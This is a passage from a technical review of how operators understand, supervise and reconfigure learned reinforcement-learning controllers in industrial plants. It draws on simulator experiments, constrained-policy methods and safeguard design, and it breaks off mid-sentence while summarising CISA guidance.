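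- the main nitrogen supply fails, and the backup takes time to start;
- a temperature control fails in the heat recovery section, and the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague repairs the fault on site.

The suggestions come from an influence diagram, a probabilistic network that includes decisions and the utilities of their outcomes. It predicts the plant's state over ten one-minute steps and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. The diagram gives only ranges, so a reinforcement-learning agent then supplies an exact number. For the first fault, the diagram recommends a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 m³ an hour and the agent suggests 5.6. If the agent's number falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range. The box also names the fault and its possible consequences.

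The table gives average times in seconds. Reaction time ends at the first switch to manual control, and response time ends at the corrective adjustment.

| Fault | Reaction, procedures only | Reaction, with AI | Response, procedures only | Response, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

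With advice, operators reacted significantly faster to the first two faults, but response time differed significantly only for the nitrogen supply fault. Neither measure differed significantly for the temperature fault. Advice therefore helped most where the fault had a definite remedy and least where the operator had to keep adjusting the reactor during a flood of alarms.

Faster recovery did not clearly make the plant safer. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) analysed data from the same experiment. They found that the advised group recovered the plant sooner and with fewer alarms, but the two groups were nearly equal in how often they recovered it and in how serious the consequences were.

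The effect on workload was also smaller than the summaries of both papers suggest. Mietkiewicz and colleagues used a standard questionnaire with six scales, and the overall score did not differ between the groups. Only one of the six scales, frustration, was lower with the AI. Heart rate was also lower, but that difference was borderline and came from 31 people.

### Did the advice reduce situation awareness?

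Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. When Mietkiewicz and colleagues interrupted participants with questions during each scenario, the group with AI scored significantly lower on monitoring and intervention, though not on planning. The groups did not differ when participants rated their own awareness after each scenario, so people who had lost some awareness apparently did not notice.

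Abbas and colleagues state in their abstract that the system increased situation awareness, but they report in their results section that awareness was lower in the group with AI. The results section is more reliable, since it agrees with the analysis by Mietkiewicz and colleagues.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the cause was over-reliance, with participants following the advice without checking it. They argue that working through a procedure takes longer but teaches the operator more about the situation. The records partly support this explanation. Participants with AI opened fewer of the detailed process screens, and eye tracking showed that they looked at the suggestion box more than at the procedures.

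Other results from the same data fit the over-reliance explanation less well. Within the group that had AI, people who acknowledged the suggestions more often scored higher on the awareness questions, and so did people who rated the system's explainability higher. If following the advice reduced awareness, the people who followed it most should have scored lowest. These correlations come from about 25 people and were picked from a large number of variables, so they don't rule out over-reliance. But they are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the group with AI looked at less of the plant because it didn't need to look at more.

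A proper test of over-reliance needs advice that is sometimes wrong, but the agent's advice in this experiment was reliable by design. Abbas and colleagues treat the agent's suggestions as ideal and measure human error by the distance from them, so an operator who follows the suggestions blindly gets the same score as one who checks them and agrees.

*Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* reports an experiment that did vary the reliability of a recommender, with which people jointly made a high-stakes decision. It tested a technique that supports people's own judgement instead of only presenting an answer. Participants who had this support were more aware of the situation, performed better and were less likely to rely on the recommender when they should not have. They could also identify its limits. The task was a single decision, not hours of plant supervision,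 but the result suggests that advice need not reduce awareness if the display keeps people thinking about the problem.

### Receiving advice and receiving a reason

The suggestion box contained both a diagnosis and an instruction, so nobody can tell which made people faster. An instruction such as "set the nitrogen flow to 5.6" would probably have saved most of the time by itself, because operators wouldn't have to search through the procedures. The diagnosis may have saved more time, had no effect, or slowed people down.

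An older experiment with a decision aid for nuclear plants has the same limitation. As Abbas and colleagues summarise it, 32 graduate students made 25 per cent fewer errors and decided 25 per cent faster when software helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal plant condition. The experiment compared having the software with having none, so it measures the value of help in general.

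To separate the two effects, researchers need at least one group that gets advice alone and another that gets advice with reasons, as in the power-plant training study. A group that gets information without advice would also be useful. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), on decision support for pilots, notes that few studies compare recommendations with other kinds of support. It describes one in which software gave pilots unobtrusive hints throughout a normal flight to help them keep a backup plan ready for an emergency, and finds the approach promising. Supervising a learned controller is more like this than like following a recommendation, since the controller acts by itself and the operator has to be ready to intervene.

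Later work from the formaldehyde simulator's research group has mainly studied the operator's state. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas et al., 2025) studies how AI decision support affects operators' bodies. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz et al., 2025) examines whether data on operators' behaviour can predict correct responses to alarms. A system that could predict a mistake could offer an explanation in time, but researchers would still have to find out which explanation prevents the mistake.

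### Liking, trusting, understanding and performing

Researchers often measure whether people like an explanation or trust the system more, because questionnaires are easy to run. But these ratings can differ from performance. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) compared paper, on-screen and AI-based procedures among 92 people in four groups, also on a formaldehyde simulator. The group with paper procedures and alarms marked by priority rated its procedures highest on average, by a slight margin, even though the AI users in the two-group comparison were faster.

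Operators' trust in a controller is useful only when its actions are correct. In a hypothetical plant, 5 per cent of a controller's actions are faulty. Without explanations, operators override 80 per cent of the faulty actions and 20 per cent of the correct ones. With explanations, they override 50 per cent of the faulty actions and 5 per cent of the correct ones. The share of correct decisions to accept or override rises from 80 to about 93 per cent, and operators trust the controller more, but they miss half of the faulty actions instead of a fifth.

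Signal detection theory, a statistical method from psychology, separates the ability to tell good actions from bad ones from the general willingness to accept them. It measures the ability as:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of faulty actions that operators override, and F is the share of correct actions they override. The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. In the example, d′ is about 1.7 without explanations and 1.6 with them. The explanations led operators to accept more actions but did not make them better at telling faulty actions from correct ones.

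Understanding is also different from performance, because an operator can understand a controller and still act too late, or follow a correct instruction without understanding it. The two awareness tests on the formaldehyde simulator show that self-ratings are a poor measure of understanding. Many proposed explanations lack even self-ratings from users, including those of TalkToAgent, whose developers judged the answers themselves.

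### Why students in short sessions are a limited guide

Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, who were students, had never worked as control-room operators. This inexperience could change the results in either direction. Students have no established habits, so they may gain more from advice than an operator who recognises the fault from its alarms. They also have less reason to reject a correct action that looks strange, because they have not spent years learning how a plant normally behaves. Experienced operators do reject such actions, and some switch off model predictive control (MPC) when they do not understand it.

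The sessions on the formaldehyde simulator lasted 15 to 18 minutes and each included a fault, so participants would soon learn to expect one. In a real plant, nothing may go wrong for weeks, and during that time operators' attention drifts and their skills fade. Mancuso (2025) describes a familiar trade-off in automation research: more automation lowers workload but can leave operators dependent on it and less prepared for a failure. Three short scenarios are too brief for such dependence to develop, so the experiment may have underestimated the loss of awareness. It may equally have overestimated the loss, since people who use a system for months learn where its advice tends to be poor.

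Researchers can study this question with working operators. Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster report in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* that electricity grid operators already have AI decision support in their control rooms, such as the GridOptions tool at the Dutch-German grid company TenneT.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would use qualified operators, a simulator of a plant like their own, and a controller trained on a CMDP with stated cost limits. The controller would run the plant by itself, but the operator could override it at any time. In some runs, the researchers would introduce a fault without telling the operator. The other runs would have to include correct actions that look wrong, because those lead operators to switch a controller off.

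| The controller's action | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Right and looks right | It starts an engine when heat demand rises | Leave it alone |
| Right but looks wrong | It starts an engine for the fifth time today, within a limit of four a day on average | Leave it alone |
| Wrong and looks wrong | It keeps heating a tank that a second thermometer shows to be too hot | Intervene |
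| Wrong but looks right | It runs smoothly, but engineers entered one emission limit incorrectly before training | Intervene |

Each operator would work with one of five displays:

1. the normal control-room screen;
2. the normal screen and the controller's next action;
3. the next action and the cost limit that decided it;
4. the next action and a simulated comparison with what the operator would usually do;
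5. the next action and a text of similar length that describes the controller in general but contains nothing about this action.

The display that shows only the next action is the baseline for measuring the effect of adding a reason. The general text is a placebo. If operators accept as many actions with it as with the real explanations, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

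Some of the faults should affect the explanation as well as the controller. If a thermometer reads 5 degrees too high, the controller will cut the heat, and the display will give the temperature limit as the reason. This explanation describes the policy accurately but is misleading about the state of the plant. An operator who finds it convincing may be slower to check the thermometer than one who had no explanation.

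The two main measures would be the share of faulty runs in which the operator steps in soon enough (correct intervention) and the share of sound runs that the operator leaves alone (correct restraint). The researchers would also record whether the plant stayed within its cost limits, how much reward it lost, and how well operators answered questions about its state. Questionnaires on trust and workload could help explain the results but could not replace these measures. The researchers should spread the runs over several weeks, with long quiet periods, and end with a session with the controller off to test whether operators can still run the plant by hand.

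The number of operators is probably the greatest obstacle. If an explanation raises the rate of correct intervention from 50 to 70 per cent, the researchers need about 90 faulty runs per display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. With six faulty runs per operator, that requires 15 operators per display. But runs by the same operator tend to be similar, and a modest correlation of 0.2 between them doubles the number to 30, or 150 operators for all five displays. Dropping the two least important displays would reduce the total to 90 operators, which is still more than most plants employ in their control rooms.

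## How would understanding help operators reconfigure a plant or change its goals?

A trained controller acts on what it learned about the plant as it was during training. When managers tighten a limit, a supplier introduces a new electricity tariff or engineers replace a machine, somebody has to judge whether the controller is still safe and doing the right job. Knowing why it acts as it does should help with that judgement, but this benefit is still a proposal. Researchers have shown in simulation that one policy can serve several limits, and engineers have traced real refinery incidents to particular limits. Neither result shows that understanding a learned controller helps operators reconfigure a plant.

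### Three kinds of change

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) describes the limits, the rewards and the plant separately, and changing each one affects an existing policy differently.

If operators change a limit, the policy's costs stay the same because neither the policy nor the plant has changed. A policy that met the old limit also meets a looser one, but leaves the extra allowance unused. It may break a tighter one. If operators change the reward, the costs again stay the same, so the policy still respects its limits but may be pursuing the wrong goal. New equipment can change any reward or cost, so a policy that was safe and profitable may no longer be either.

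| Change | What the operator needs to know | Who would normally authorise it | Is the trained policy still valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a limit | Why the limit exists, how close the plant runs to it, and what else will move | Operators, within a range set by engineers; engineers or managers for safety and legal limits | Safe under a looser limit, but no longer the best if the old limit was binding; a tighter limit needs a new check |
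| Changing what is rewarded | Which goals conflict, and whether the new goal changes the best action | Managers set the priorities and engineers turn them into a reward | It still meets its limits but may no longer be the best policy |
| Altering equipment | Which responses, delays and costs have changed | Engineers and plant management | Unknown until engineers test it |

The column on authority follows practice in model predictive control (MPC). In the refinery controllers that Elnawawi and colleagues describe, operators can move operating limits, while engineers set the economic coefficients when they design the controller and must keep them up to date. A learned controller makes this division less clear, because moving a limit may require new training, which operators cannot do on shift. The owner may also want to approve a retrained policy before it goes live. According to Dulac-Arnold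 and colleagues, system owners usually require a new policy to reach a minimum level of performance before they give it access.

### The eco and boost machine after a change

The machine described earlier earns 6 an hour in eco and 10 in boost, and an hour of boost causes 1 unit of wear. With average wear limited to 0.25 units an hour, the best policy boosts a quarter of the time and earns an average of 7 an hour. The price of wear is then λ = 4.

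If d is the wear limit and w is the wear caused by an hour of boost, the best share of hours to spend in boost is d/w, capped at 1. While the limit binds, its Lagrange multiplier is 4/w.

If managers raise the limit from 0.25 to 0.5, the best policy boosts half the time and earns 8. This is a gain of 1, which equals the price of wear times the increase in the limit (4 × 0.25). Above a limit of 1, the machine can boost all the time, so the price is zero. If engineers instead keep the old limit but fit equipment that halves the wear from boosting, the best policy also boosts half the time and earns 8. The price of wear is then 8, because each unit of wear now allows two hours of boost.

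| Wear limit | Original machine: hours in boost | Original machine: reward | New equipment: hours in boost | New equipment: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 7 | 50% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 8 | 100% | 10 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 2 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10 |

After either change, a fixed network keeps boosting a quarter of the time and earns a reward of 7 until engineers adapt it. The lost reward triggers no alarm, because the machine is using only half its wear allowance. An operator who knows that the wear limit had restricted boosting can see that the controller now has room to boost more, while someone who has only watched the machine may think a quarter of the time is the right amount.

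Equipment also gets worse. If ageing raises the wear from boosting to 1.5 units, the same fixed network averages 0.375 and breaks the limit. The best policy would then boost a sixth of the time and earn about 6.67.

A change in the reward may not require a new policy. If the product price falls and boost earns 8 instead of 10, the reward drops to 6.5 and the price of wear to 2, but boosting a quarter of the time is still best, so retraining would produce the same policy. The best action changes only when boost earns less than eco. If boost earned 5 an hour, for example, the fixed network would earn 5.75, while a machine that stayed in eco would earn 6.

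The polymerisation study, *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, has a similar result. Brandner and Lucia trained separate agents for three goals: the most product, the shortest batch, and both together. For each goal, they searched 96 combinations of training settings. The resulting agents performed similarly, because making product as fast as possible also finishes the batch soonest. An engineer who knew this in advance could have switched between the first two goals without retraining.

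### Using prices to find a bottleneck

If a limit binds week after week at a high price, removing it may be worth the expense. Suppose each unit of reward in the eco and boost example is worth €10. Equipment that halves the wear from boosting then earns an extra €10 an hour, or €87,600 over a year of continuous running, which managers can compare with the cost of the equipment.

The price is reliable only for small changes. At a limit of 0.25, a price of 4 implies that raising the limit to 2 will gain 7, but the true gain is 3 because the machine already boosts all the time at a limit of 1. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that the best attainable reward is a concave function of the limit, so each further loosening of the same size gains no more than the one before. The price at the current limit can therefore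 overstate the gain from a large loosening and understate the loss from a large tightening.

Another limit may also bind. If an electricity contract lets the machine boost for at most 30 per cent of the time, raising the wear limit to 0.5 increases the reward only to 7.2. The wear limit's Lagrange multiplier does not show this in advance, because the electricity limit has a multiplier of zero until it binds. The wear multiplier also leaves out anything that the engineers did not model. If boosting spoils some of the product and the reward does not count spoiled product, the multiplier of 4 overstates the benefit of raising the wear limit.

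The price may also be inaccurate because the multiplier fluctuates during training. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents that act on camera images, these fluctuations kept a Lagrangian method from consistently meeting its limits. Before spending money on a bottleneck, engineers could check the price by training at two nearby limits and comparing the rewards.

The bottleneck may be far from where the operator notices a problem. At the Burnaby refinery, Elnawawi and colleagues traced a fall in the cracker's feed rate to the de-ethaniser, a downstream column that separates out ethane and lighter gases. For several hours, the controller had been adding steam to the column's reboiler to keep the ethane content and a tray temperature within their limits. The pressure difference across the column then rose sharply, and the controller had to cut the feed. Plant engineers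 thought the most likely cause was lighter crude oil and a build-up of ethane. More pumping capacity at the front of the unit would not have helped. But this was one incident, and enlarging the column would be worthwhile only if it kept limiting the feed under normal conditions.

A limit can also be worth keeping when it is expensive. In the other Burnaby incident, the controller repeatedly lowered the temperature at the outlet of the riser, the chamber where hot catalyst cracks the oil, because the pressure difference across the catalyst supply valve was already at its lower limit. The controller had three ways to raise that difference. One was at its own limit, and the economic coefficients favoured changing the riser temperature over changing the feed rate. An operator could restore the temperature by relaxing the limit on the pressure difference, but that limit stops hydrocarbons from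 flowing backwards into the regenerator, where they could explode. The price of a limit measures only what the plant loses by keeping it, so the operator also has to know what the limit is for.

### When a clamped limit reverses a move

An invented refinery example shows how clamping one limit can reverse a move, as in the two-variable illustration by Elnawawi and colleagues. The controller can change the feed rate by x and the reactor temperature by y, and it earns x + 2y. It has to respect three limits:

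- compressor load: x + y ≤ 6
- reactor temperature: y ≤ 4
- pressure difference across a column: 2x + y ≤ 10

The best move is to raise the temperature by 4 and the feed by 2, which earns 10. The column's pressure difference reaches 8, safely below its limit.

Now suppose an operator distrusts the column's pressure gauge and tightens the column's pressure limit from 10 to 2. Raising the temperature earns more than raising the feed for the same load on the column, so the controller still raises the temperature by 4. To stay within the new limit, it then has to lower the feed by 1 when it should have raised it, and it earns 7.

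The next operator may treat the symptom by forbidding any cut in feed. The controller then leaves the feed unchanged and raises the temperature by only 2, which earns 4. Each operator's decision was reasonable on its own, but together they reduced the plant's earnings from a possible 10 to 4. An operator who could see that the column limit was binding, and that a colleague had narrowed it, would check the gauge and restore the limit.

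The clamp also makes the column look like the bottleneck. Before the clamp, the compressor limit had a Lagrange multiplier of 1 and the column limit had a multiplier of zero. With the clamp in place and the feed free to fall, the compressor's multiplier is zero and the column's is 0.5. If nobody remembers the clamp, a manager could conclude from months of records that the plant needs a bigger column. Engineers should therefore ask who last changed a binding limit before they treat it as a property of the equipment.

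A learned policy with fixed weights doesn't react to a clamp, so it can't surprise anyone in this way. The problem does occur with policies that accept new limits while they run.

### Policies that take the limit as an input

A budgeted Markov decision process, which Boutilier and Lu introduced in 2016, trains one policy for a whole range of limits instead of a single one. The limit, or budget β, becomes an input to the policy alongside the plant measurements. Carrara and colleagues extended the method to continuous measurements and to systems whose behaviour the software has to learn from data. Their policy works as follows:

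1. Estimate the expected reward and the expected cost of each available action.
2. Discard every action that a mixture of other actions could beat.
3. Find the two remaining actions whose costs, q₁ and q₂, lie on either side of the budget.
4. Take the costlier action with probability (β − q₁)/(q₂ − q₁), and the other one the rest of the time.
5. Along with the action, set the budget for the next step.

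In the eco and boost example, q₁ is 0 and q₂ is 1, so the probability of boosting equals the budget β. When an operator raises β from 0.25 to 0.5, the machine boosts half the time without retraining.

During training, the software draws budgets at random from the whole permitted range, so the policy learns both cautious and bold behaviour. Carrara and colleagues tested this on a simulated dialogue system and simulated driving. They also proved that the method's repeated updates do not always bring its estimates closer together, so training is not guaranteed to converge, although it did in their experiments.

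Operators benefit from being able to compare limits before choosing one. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue that this is closer to practice than using a fixed limit, because people may accept a small violation in return for a large improvement. A control-room screen could show something like the first three columns of the eco and boost table. An operator choosing between limits of 0.5 and 1 would see that the looser one adds 2 to the reward and doubles the wear.

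A newer design could also say why it refuses an action. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, give the policy a running budget δ. In the simplest version, which works when the plant has no randomness, a step with cost c changes the budget to:

δ′ = (δ − c)/γ

With a budget of 10, a cost of 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the next budget is about 9.09. The software permits an action only if the lowest total cost that later behaviour could achieve still fits within the budget. A screen could therefore show that the controller did not boost because even the gentlest way of finishing the batch would cause 3 units of wear and only 2 remained. When the plant behaves randomly, this exact calculation no longer works, and the method has to track a different quantity.

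The estimate of the lowest possible cost does not depend on the reward. If managers changed the goal but not the equipment, engineers could probably keep this estimate and retrain only the part that pursues reward. Brahmanage and Kumar also say that the method generalises to any budget and extends to several costs. They trained it on recorded data, including ship movements in the Singapore Strait. A plant that has always run gently would have few records of what happens at a much looser limit, so its operator should be cautious about the claim that the method works for any budget.

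*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) controls one policy through a target return, the total reward the policy should aim for. Lowering the target can make the policy behave more safely, so one policy can serve several cost limits, while some of the other methods tested need a separate policy for each. At a cost limit of 20, the paper's method was the only method tested that met the limit in every task. But operators think in terms of limits, so someone would still have to find the target return that matches each one.

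A policy that accepts a limit as an input may still fail to meet it. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests a method that adapts to new limits by switching between policies. With a cost limit of 10 in one group of simulated tasks and 5 in the others, the better of its two versions met the limit in 18 of 38 tasks. With looser limits of 20 and 10, it did so in 28. The benchmark's designers intended looser limits, which may explain part of the difference. The tighter limits may still fall within the range covered by the training data, so these failures may not show how the method performs outside that range.

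Training doesn't determine how the network behaves outside the range of limits it was trained on. If engineers trained an eco and boost network on limits between 0 and 0.5 units of wear an hour and an operator entered 0.8, the network might keep boosting half the time and leave the extra allowance unused, or it might boost all the time and cause 1 unit of wear an hour. The screen should accept only limits that engineers have tested, and it should show the wear they measured beside the requested limit.

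A policy can also meet a limit and be useless. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports results from a set of simulated tasks that all had the same cost limit of 20. Returns fell to near zero for every method in two of the tasks, while policies still earned high rewards in the walking and running tasks. A limit that works in one part of a plant may therefore be far too strict in another, so an operator needs to see the expected reward as well as the expected cost.

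### Editing a readable policy

Operators could also change a readable policy directly. Bosio and Mueller argue that interpretability should include the ability to modify a learned controller "with a clear understanding of the consequences". Their two demonstrations in simulation show that policies written as programs can be short and effective, but they do not show that people can edit them safely.

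Suppose the policy for the eco and boost machine is a single line, "boost every fourth hour". Anyone can change "fourth" to "second", but to judge whether the change is right, an operator has to know that the interval is the wear per boost divided by the wear limit. The operator can then see that the change is correct if the limit doubles or if new equipment halves the wear per boost. An operator who doesn't know this might make the same change because demand has risen, and double the wear on a machine whose limit has not changed.

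Recipes are probably the easiest form to edit, because experts already sometimes adjust the values in conventional recipes to suit the state of the plant. With the polymerisation recipe, an operator could also fix the reactor temperature for a phase and let the network choose the controller gains that follow. Brandner and Lucia did not test this, and an unusual temperature could still take the network outside the conditions it was trained on.

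In a decision tree, an operator can change a threshold or the action at the end of a branch. Lowering an engine's start temperature from 62 °C to 60 °C, for example, is a small edit with an obvious immediate effect. But its effect on the daily number of starts is not obvious, so an edited tree needs the same check in simulation as a pruned one.

Editing an equation can sometimes change a controller's goal exactly. The cart-and-pole equation described earlier contains the cart's position ρ as a separate term. If an engineer replaces ρ with ρ − 0.5, the controller will balance the pole half a unit to the right of the old target. The physics is the same everywhere on the track, so the controller will behave as before, only closer to one end. An engineer could do the same to a neural network by subtracting 0.5 from its position reading. In both cases the engineer needs to know the plant to judge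 whether the edit is safe, although the equation makes it easier to see that position enters only once. Hein and colleagues let experts decide in advance which mathematical operations count as simple, so a plant could favour equations its staff can edit.

The reasons behind a program can be unclear even when every line is easy to read. The pendulum program of Bosio and Mueller switches from swinging to balancing at 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, from upright. The motor provides only a sixth of the torque needed to lift the pendulum from horizontal, so it can hold the pendulum still only within about 10 degrees of upright. The program relies on momentum to carry the pendulum from 29 degrees to within that range. The code doesn't explain this, so someone who changed the threshold or fitted a weaker motor would have to work it out or run the simulation again.

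Operators can therefore make an edit quickly, but checking it takes longer. It would be sensible to let operators change named values within a tested range and to leave structural changes, such as a new branch or term, to engineers. If engineers later retrain the controller, they also need a record of each manual edit and its purpose, because retraining may undo the edit without warning.

### When equipment or tariffs change

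Operators cannot handle every change by adjusting settings on a screen. Lademann and colleagues note that after a change in equipment or tariffs, engineers may have to adapt the simulation model as well as retrain the controller, and that retraining generally includes a new search for good training settings.

Adding a fifth component with three settings at the ETA Research Factory would triple the controller's 81 action combinations, and the trained network has no output for the new component. The engineers would need to model it and calibrate the simulator again. That takes considerable work because manufacturers often do not disclose how their local controllers behave. The existing calibration left some problems unresolved, since several parameters ended at the edge of their permitted range. The old rule-based controller might also no longer be a suitable reference for the reward weights.

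A new tariff can require changes to the controller even if the equipment stays the same. The ETA controller observes current energy prices, so it can respond to an ordinary rise or fall. But if the supplier started charging for the month's highest power demand, the controller would need a measurement it doesn't currently receive, the highest demand so far. The engineers would have to add this to the state and change the reward.

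Understanding the existing policy could help engineers decide what to change first. If a new tariff brought larger swings in the electricity price, retraining the ETA controller might reproduce its failure to use them. Engineers who knew the likely causes, such as the missing forecasts, would correct those before retraining. Separate estimates of each part of the reward can also show what the existing policy would earn under new weights, though not what a better policy could earn.

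Some changes are unplanned. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the example of a pump that slowly loses efficiency, and they describe robust training as one response. This method chooses the policy that performs best under the worst of several possible versions of the plant. If an hour of boost might cause anything from 0.5 to 1.5 units of wear, a robustly trained policy would boost for a sixth of the time. It would stay within the limit of 0.25 however the machine aged, but it would earn 6.67 even when the machine was in good condition and could have earned 8. Operators would need to know that the policy allows for the worst case, because otherwise they might mistake the unused allowance for a fault and loosen the limit.

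Engineers also have to test a retrained policy before it runs the plant. They can estimate its performance from records of the old controller, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that this becomes harder the more the two policies differ. The estimate is therefore least reliable after a major change to the plant, when operators also have the most new behaviour to learn.

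## Do operators need to understand the controller if other safeguards exist?

Good explanations of learned controllers are hard to produce, and researchers have barely tested them with working operators, so a plant manager could reasonably spend the money on safeguards instead. Safeguards can prevent much of the physical harm a bad controller might cause, even if nobody understands its policy. They are much less effective against a controller that stays within every limit but performs poorly or pursues an outdated goal. Researchers do not appear to have compared the two approaches experimentally, so the case for each rests on engineering reasoning, experience with older automation and a few real deployments.

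### The case for relying on safeguards

A plant can use two safeguards besides the action masks, fallback controllers and independent safety systems described earlier. One is a tested operating range, the set of conditions in which engineers have tried the controller. When the plant leaves that range, software switches to a simpler form of control. The other is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the controller cannot drive a model of the plant into a forbidden state from any starting condition in a stated set.

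Engineers can test most of these safeguards directly, for example by feeding a false reading of 90 °C into a shutdown system and checking whether the burner stops. It is much harder to test whether an explanation leads an operator to the right decision. Safeguards also respond at once and don't depend on anyone's attention, whereas nobody could study all 480 decisions the ETA controller makes in a day.

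An independent shutdown system can make accidents very rare even if nobody knows why the controller made a dangerous decision. Suppose a learned controller would dangerously overheat a tank once every ten years, and the shutdown system fails to respond to 1 in 100 such events. The expected accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one accident in 1,000 years.

That calculation assumes that the controller and the shutdown system fail for unrelated reasons. If they share a thermometer, and a fault in it causes a tenth of the dangerous events, the shutdown system will miss all of those and 1% of the others. The accident rate becomes 0.1 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109 a year, or one accident in about 92 years. The remedy is to add a second thermometer, which doesn't require an explanation of the policy.

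Formal verification is the strongest safeguard when it is feasible, because a proof covers every situation within its stated range, including those that testing could miss. However, the proof applies to a model of the plant, which may be inaccurate. The ETA simulator misjudged gas use by 5 per cent even after calibration, so a proof for that plant would have to allow for errors of at least that size.

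Operators already depend on equipment they cannot inspect. Manufacturers often keep the logic of their local controllers secret, and the compressed-air plant described earlier ran on a proprietary controller before anyone tried a learned one. Operators know what each device is for and what happens when it fails, which is usually enough. The comparison works less well for a supervisory controller, which trades several goals against one another. "It holds the pressure at 8 bar" fully describes a pressure controller, but a policy that balances gas costs, wear and heat supply needs a longer description.

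### What safeguards leave to the operator

Safeguards enforce only the limits their designers included. In the ETA heating network, for example, if the middle of the buffer tank is at 50 °C and the top is at 60 °C, the supply is 10 degrees too cold for production, but the fallback stays off because the middle is still above its 45 °C limit. The learned controller's average shortfall of 3.5 degrees on the real plant was this type of failure, in which service can be poor without crossing a safety limit.

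The fallback also does not fix the cause of a problem. If the policy itself drove the temperature out of range, it may do so again once it resumes control, and the plant could alternate between the two controllers until somebody investigates. Lademann and colleagues do not report how often the fallback took over, so their trial is weak evidence of how well it works.

The best-known argument for understanding concerns what happens when automation gives up. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. What remains is watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both harder:

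1. People are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research showing that attention lapses after about half an hour when little happens.
2. Manual skills fade when operators do not use them, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one.
3. Taking over requires a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that process operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An emergency does not allow that time.
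4. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions one by one. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Bainbridge's argument was about automation with explicit rules, but it applies at least as strongly to a learned policy. A safeguard that returns control to the operator whenever the plant leaves the tested range does so in the conditions that engineers know least about. If the policy has also been holding the plant close to several limits, the operator has little time to act.

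A fallback controller can take over so that the operator does not have to, provided it suits the conditions. But a simple fallback could make the same mistake as the refinery temperature loop described earlier, which did the opposite of what the plant needed when a blower failed.

Bainbridge's argument also supports practice at least as much as explanation. An operator who has read a perfect account of the policy but has not run the plant by hand for a year will still be slow. Bainbridge recommended regular practice, on the plant or a simulator, but noted that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

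The concern persists in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance on AI in the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and other US bodies wrote it with agencies from six other countries. The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety information that the AI has also missed.

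### Four test situations

The table sets both approaches against four situations that a plant could plausibly meet.

| Situation | Safeguard that could catch it | Information that would help the operator |
|---|---|---|
| A thermometer reads 5 °C too low | An independent safety system with its own thermometer | A second measurement to compare with the first |
| The controller starts an engine for the fifth time today, correctly | None needed | The limit is an average of four a day, and some of the allowance is left |
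| A boiler slowly loses efficiency inside all limits | None of the five listed above | Actual fuel use compared with expected fuel use over several weeks |
| Managers switch the goal from low cost to low emissions | None of the five listed above | The goal the controller was trained for, and what each action gains under it |

Suppose the faulty thermometer shows 83 °C when the tank is at 88 °C, above its 85 °C limit. The policy, the mask and the fallback all use the wrong reading, so heating continues. An explanation based on that reading would make matters worse by showing the tank as safely below its limit. A safety system with its own thermometer, set to trip at 87 °C, would stop the burner. Operators can catch smaller errors by comparing instruments. CISA advises owners to train operators to check AI output against other sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

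The fifth engine start is the reverse case. The safeguards correctly do nothing, but the operator can't tell from this that the start was sensible, and may switch the controller off. An alarm for unusual actions could make this worse. If it flags 1 per cent of sound decisions, it produces 4.8 false alarms a day, or 96 for each real fault if one occurs every 20 days. An explanation that shows the average limit and the remaining allowance would help more.

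Neither approach, as usually described, detects the ageing boiler. Suppose its efficiency falls by 0.05 percentage points a day, while normal day-to-day variation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. After a month, the loss is no larger than a typical daily fluctuation. But if an engineer compares the average for the latest 30 days with the average for the previous 30, the difference is 1.5 points with a standard error of about 0.4, so the decline is easy to detect.

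Even with other safeguards, the engineer still has to find out whether the boiler or the policy is causing poor performance. CISA recommends that a plant return to conventional control when the AI's performance falls below a set threshold, but a worn boiler might trigger that switch even if the controller is sound. Running the old controller for a few days under similar conditions would help to identify the cause.

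When managers change the goal, the controller can stay within every limit but keep saving money that they would now rather spend on lowering emissions. Separate estimates of each part of the reward would reveal this, as would a written record of the training goal that engineers check whenever priorities change. In this case, the operator needs to understand what the controller was trained to achieve, but not how its neural network works.

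### What official guidance asks for

CISA's guidance asks for both safeguards and understanding. On manual control, it recommends that owners:

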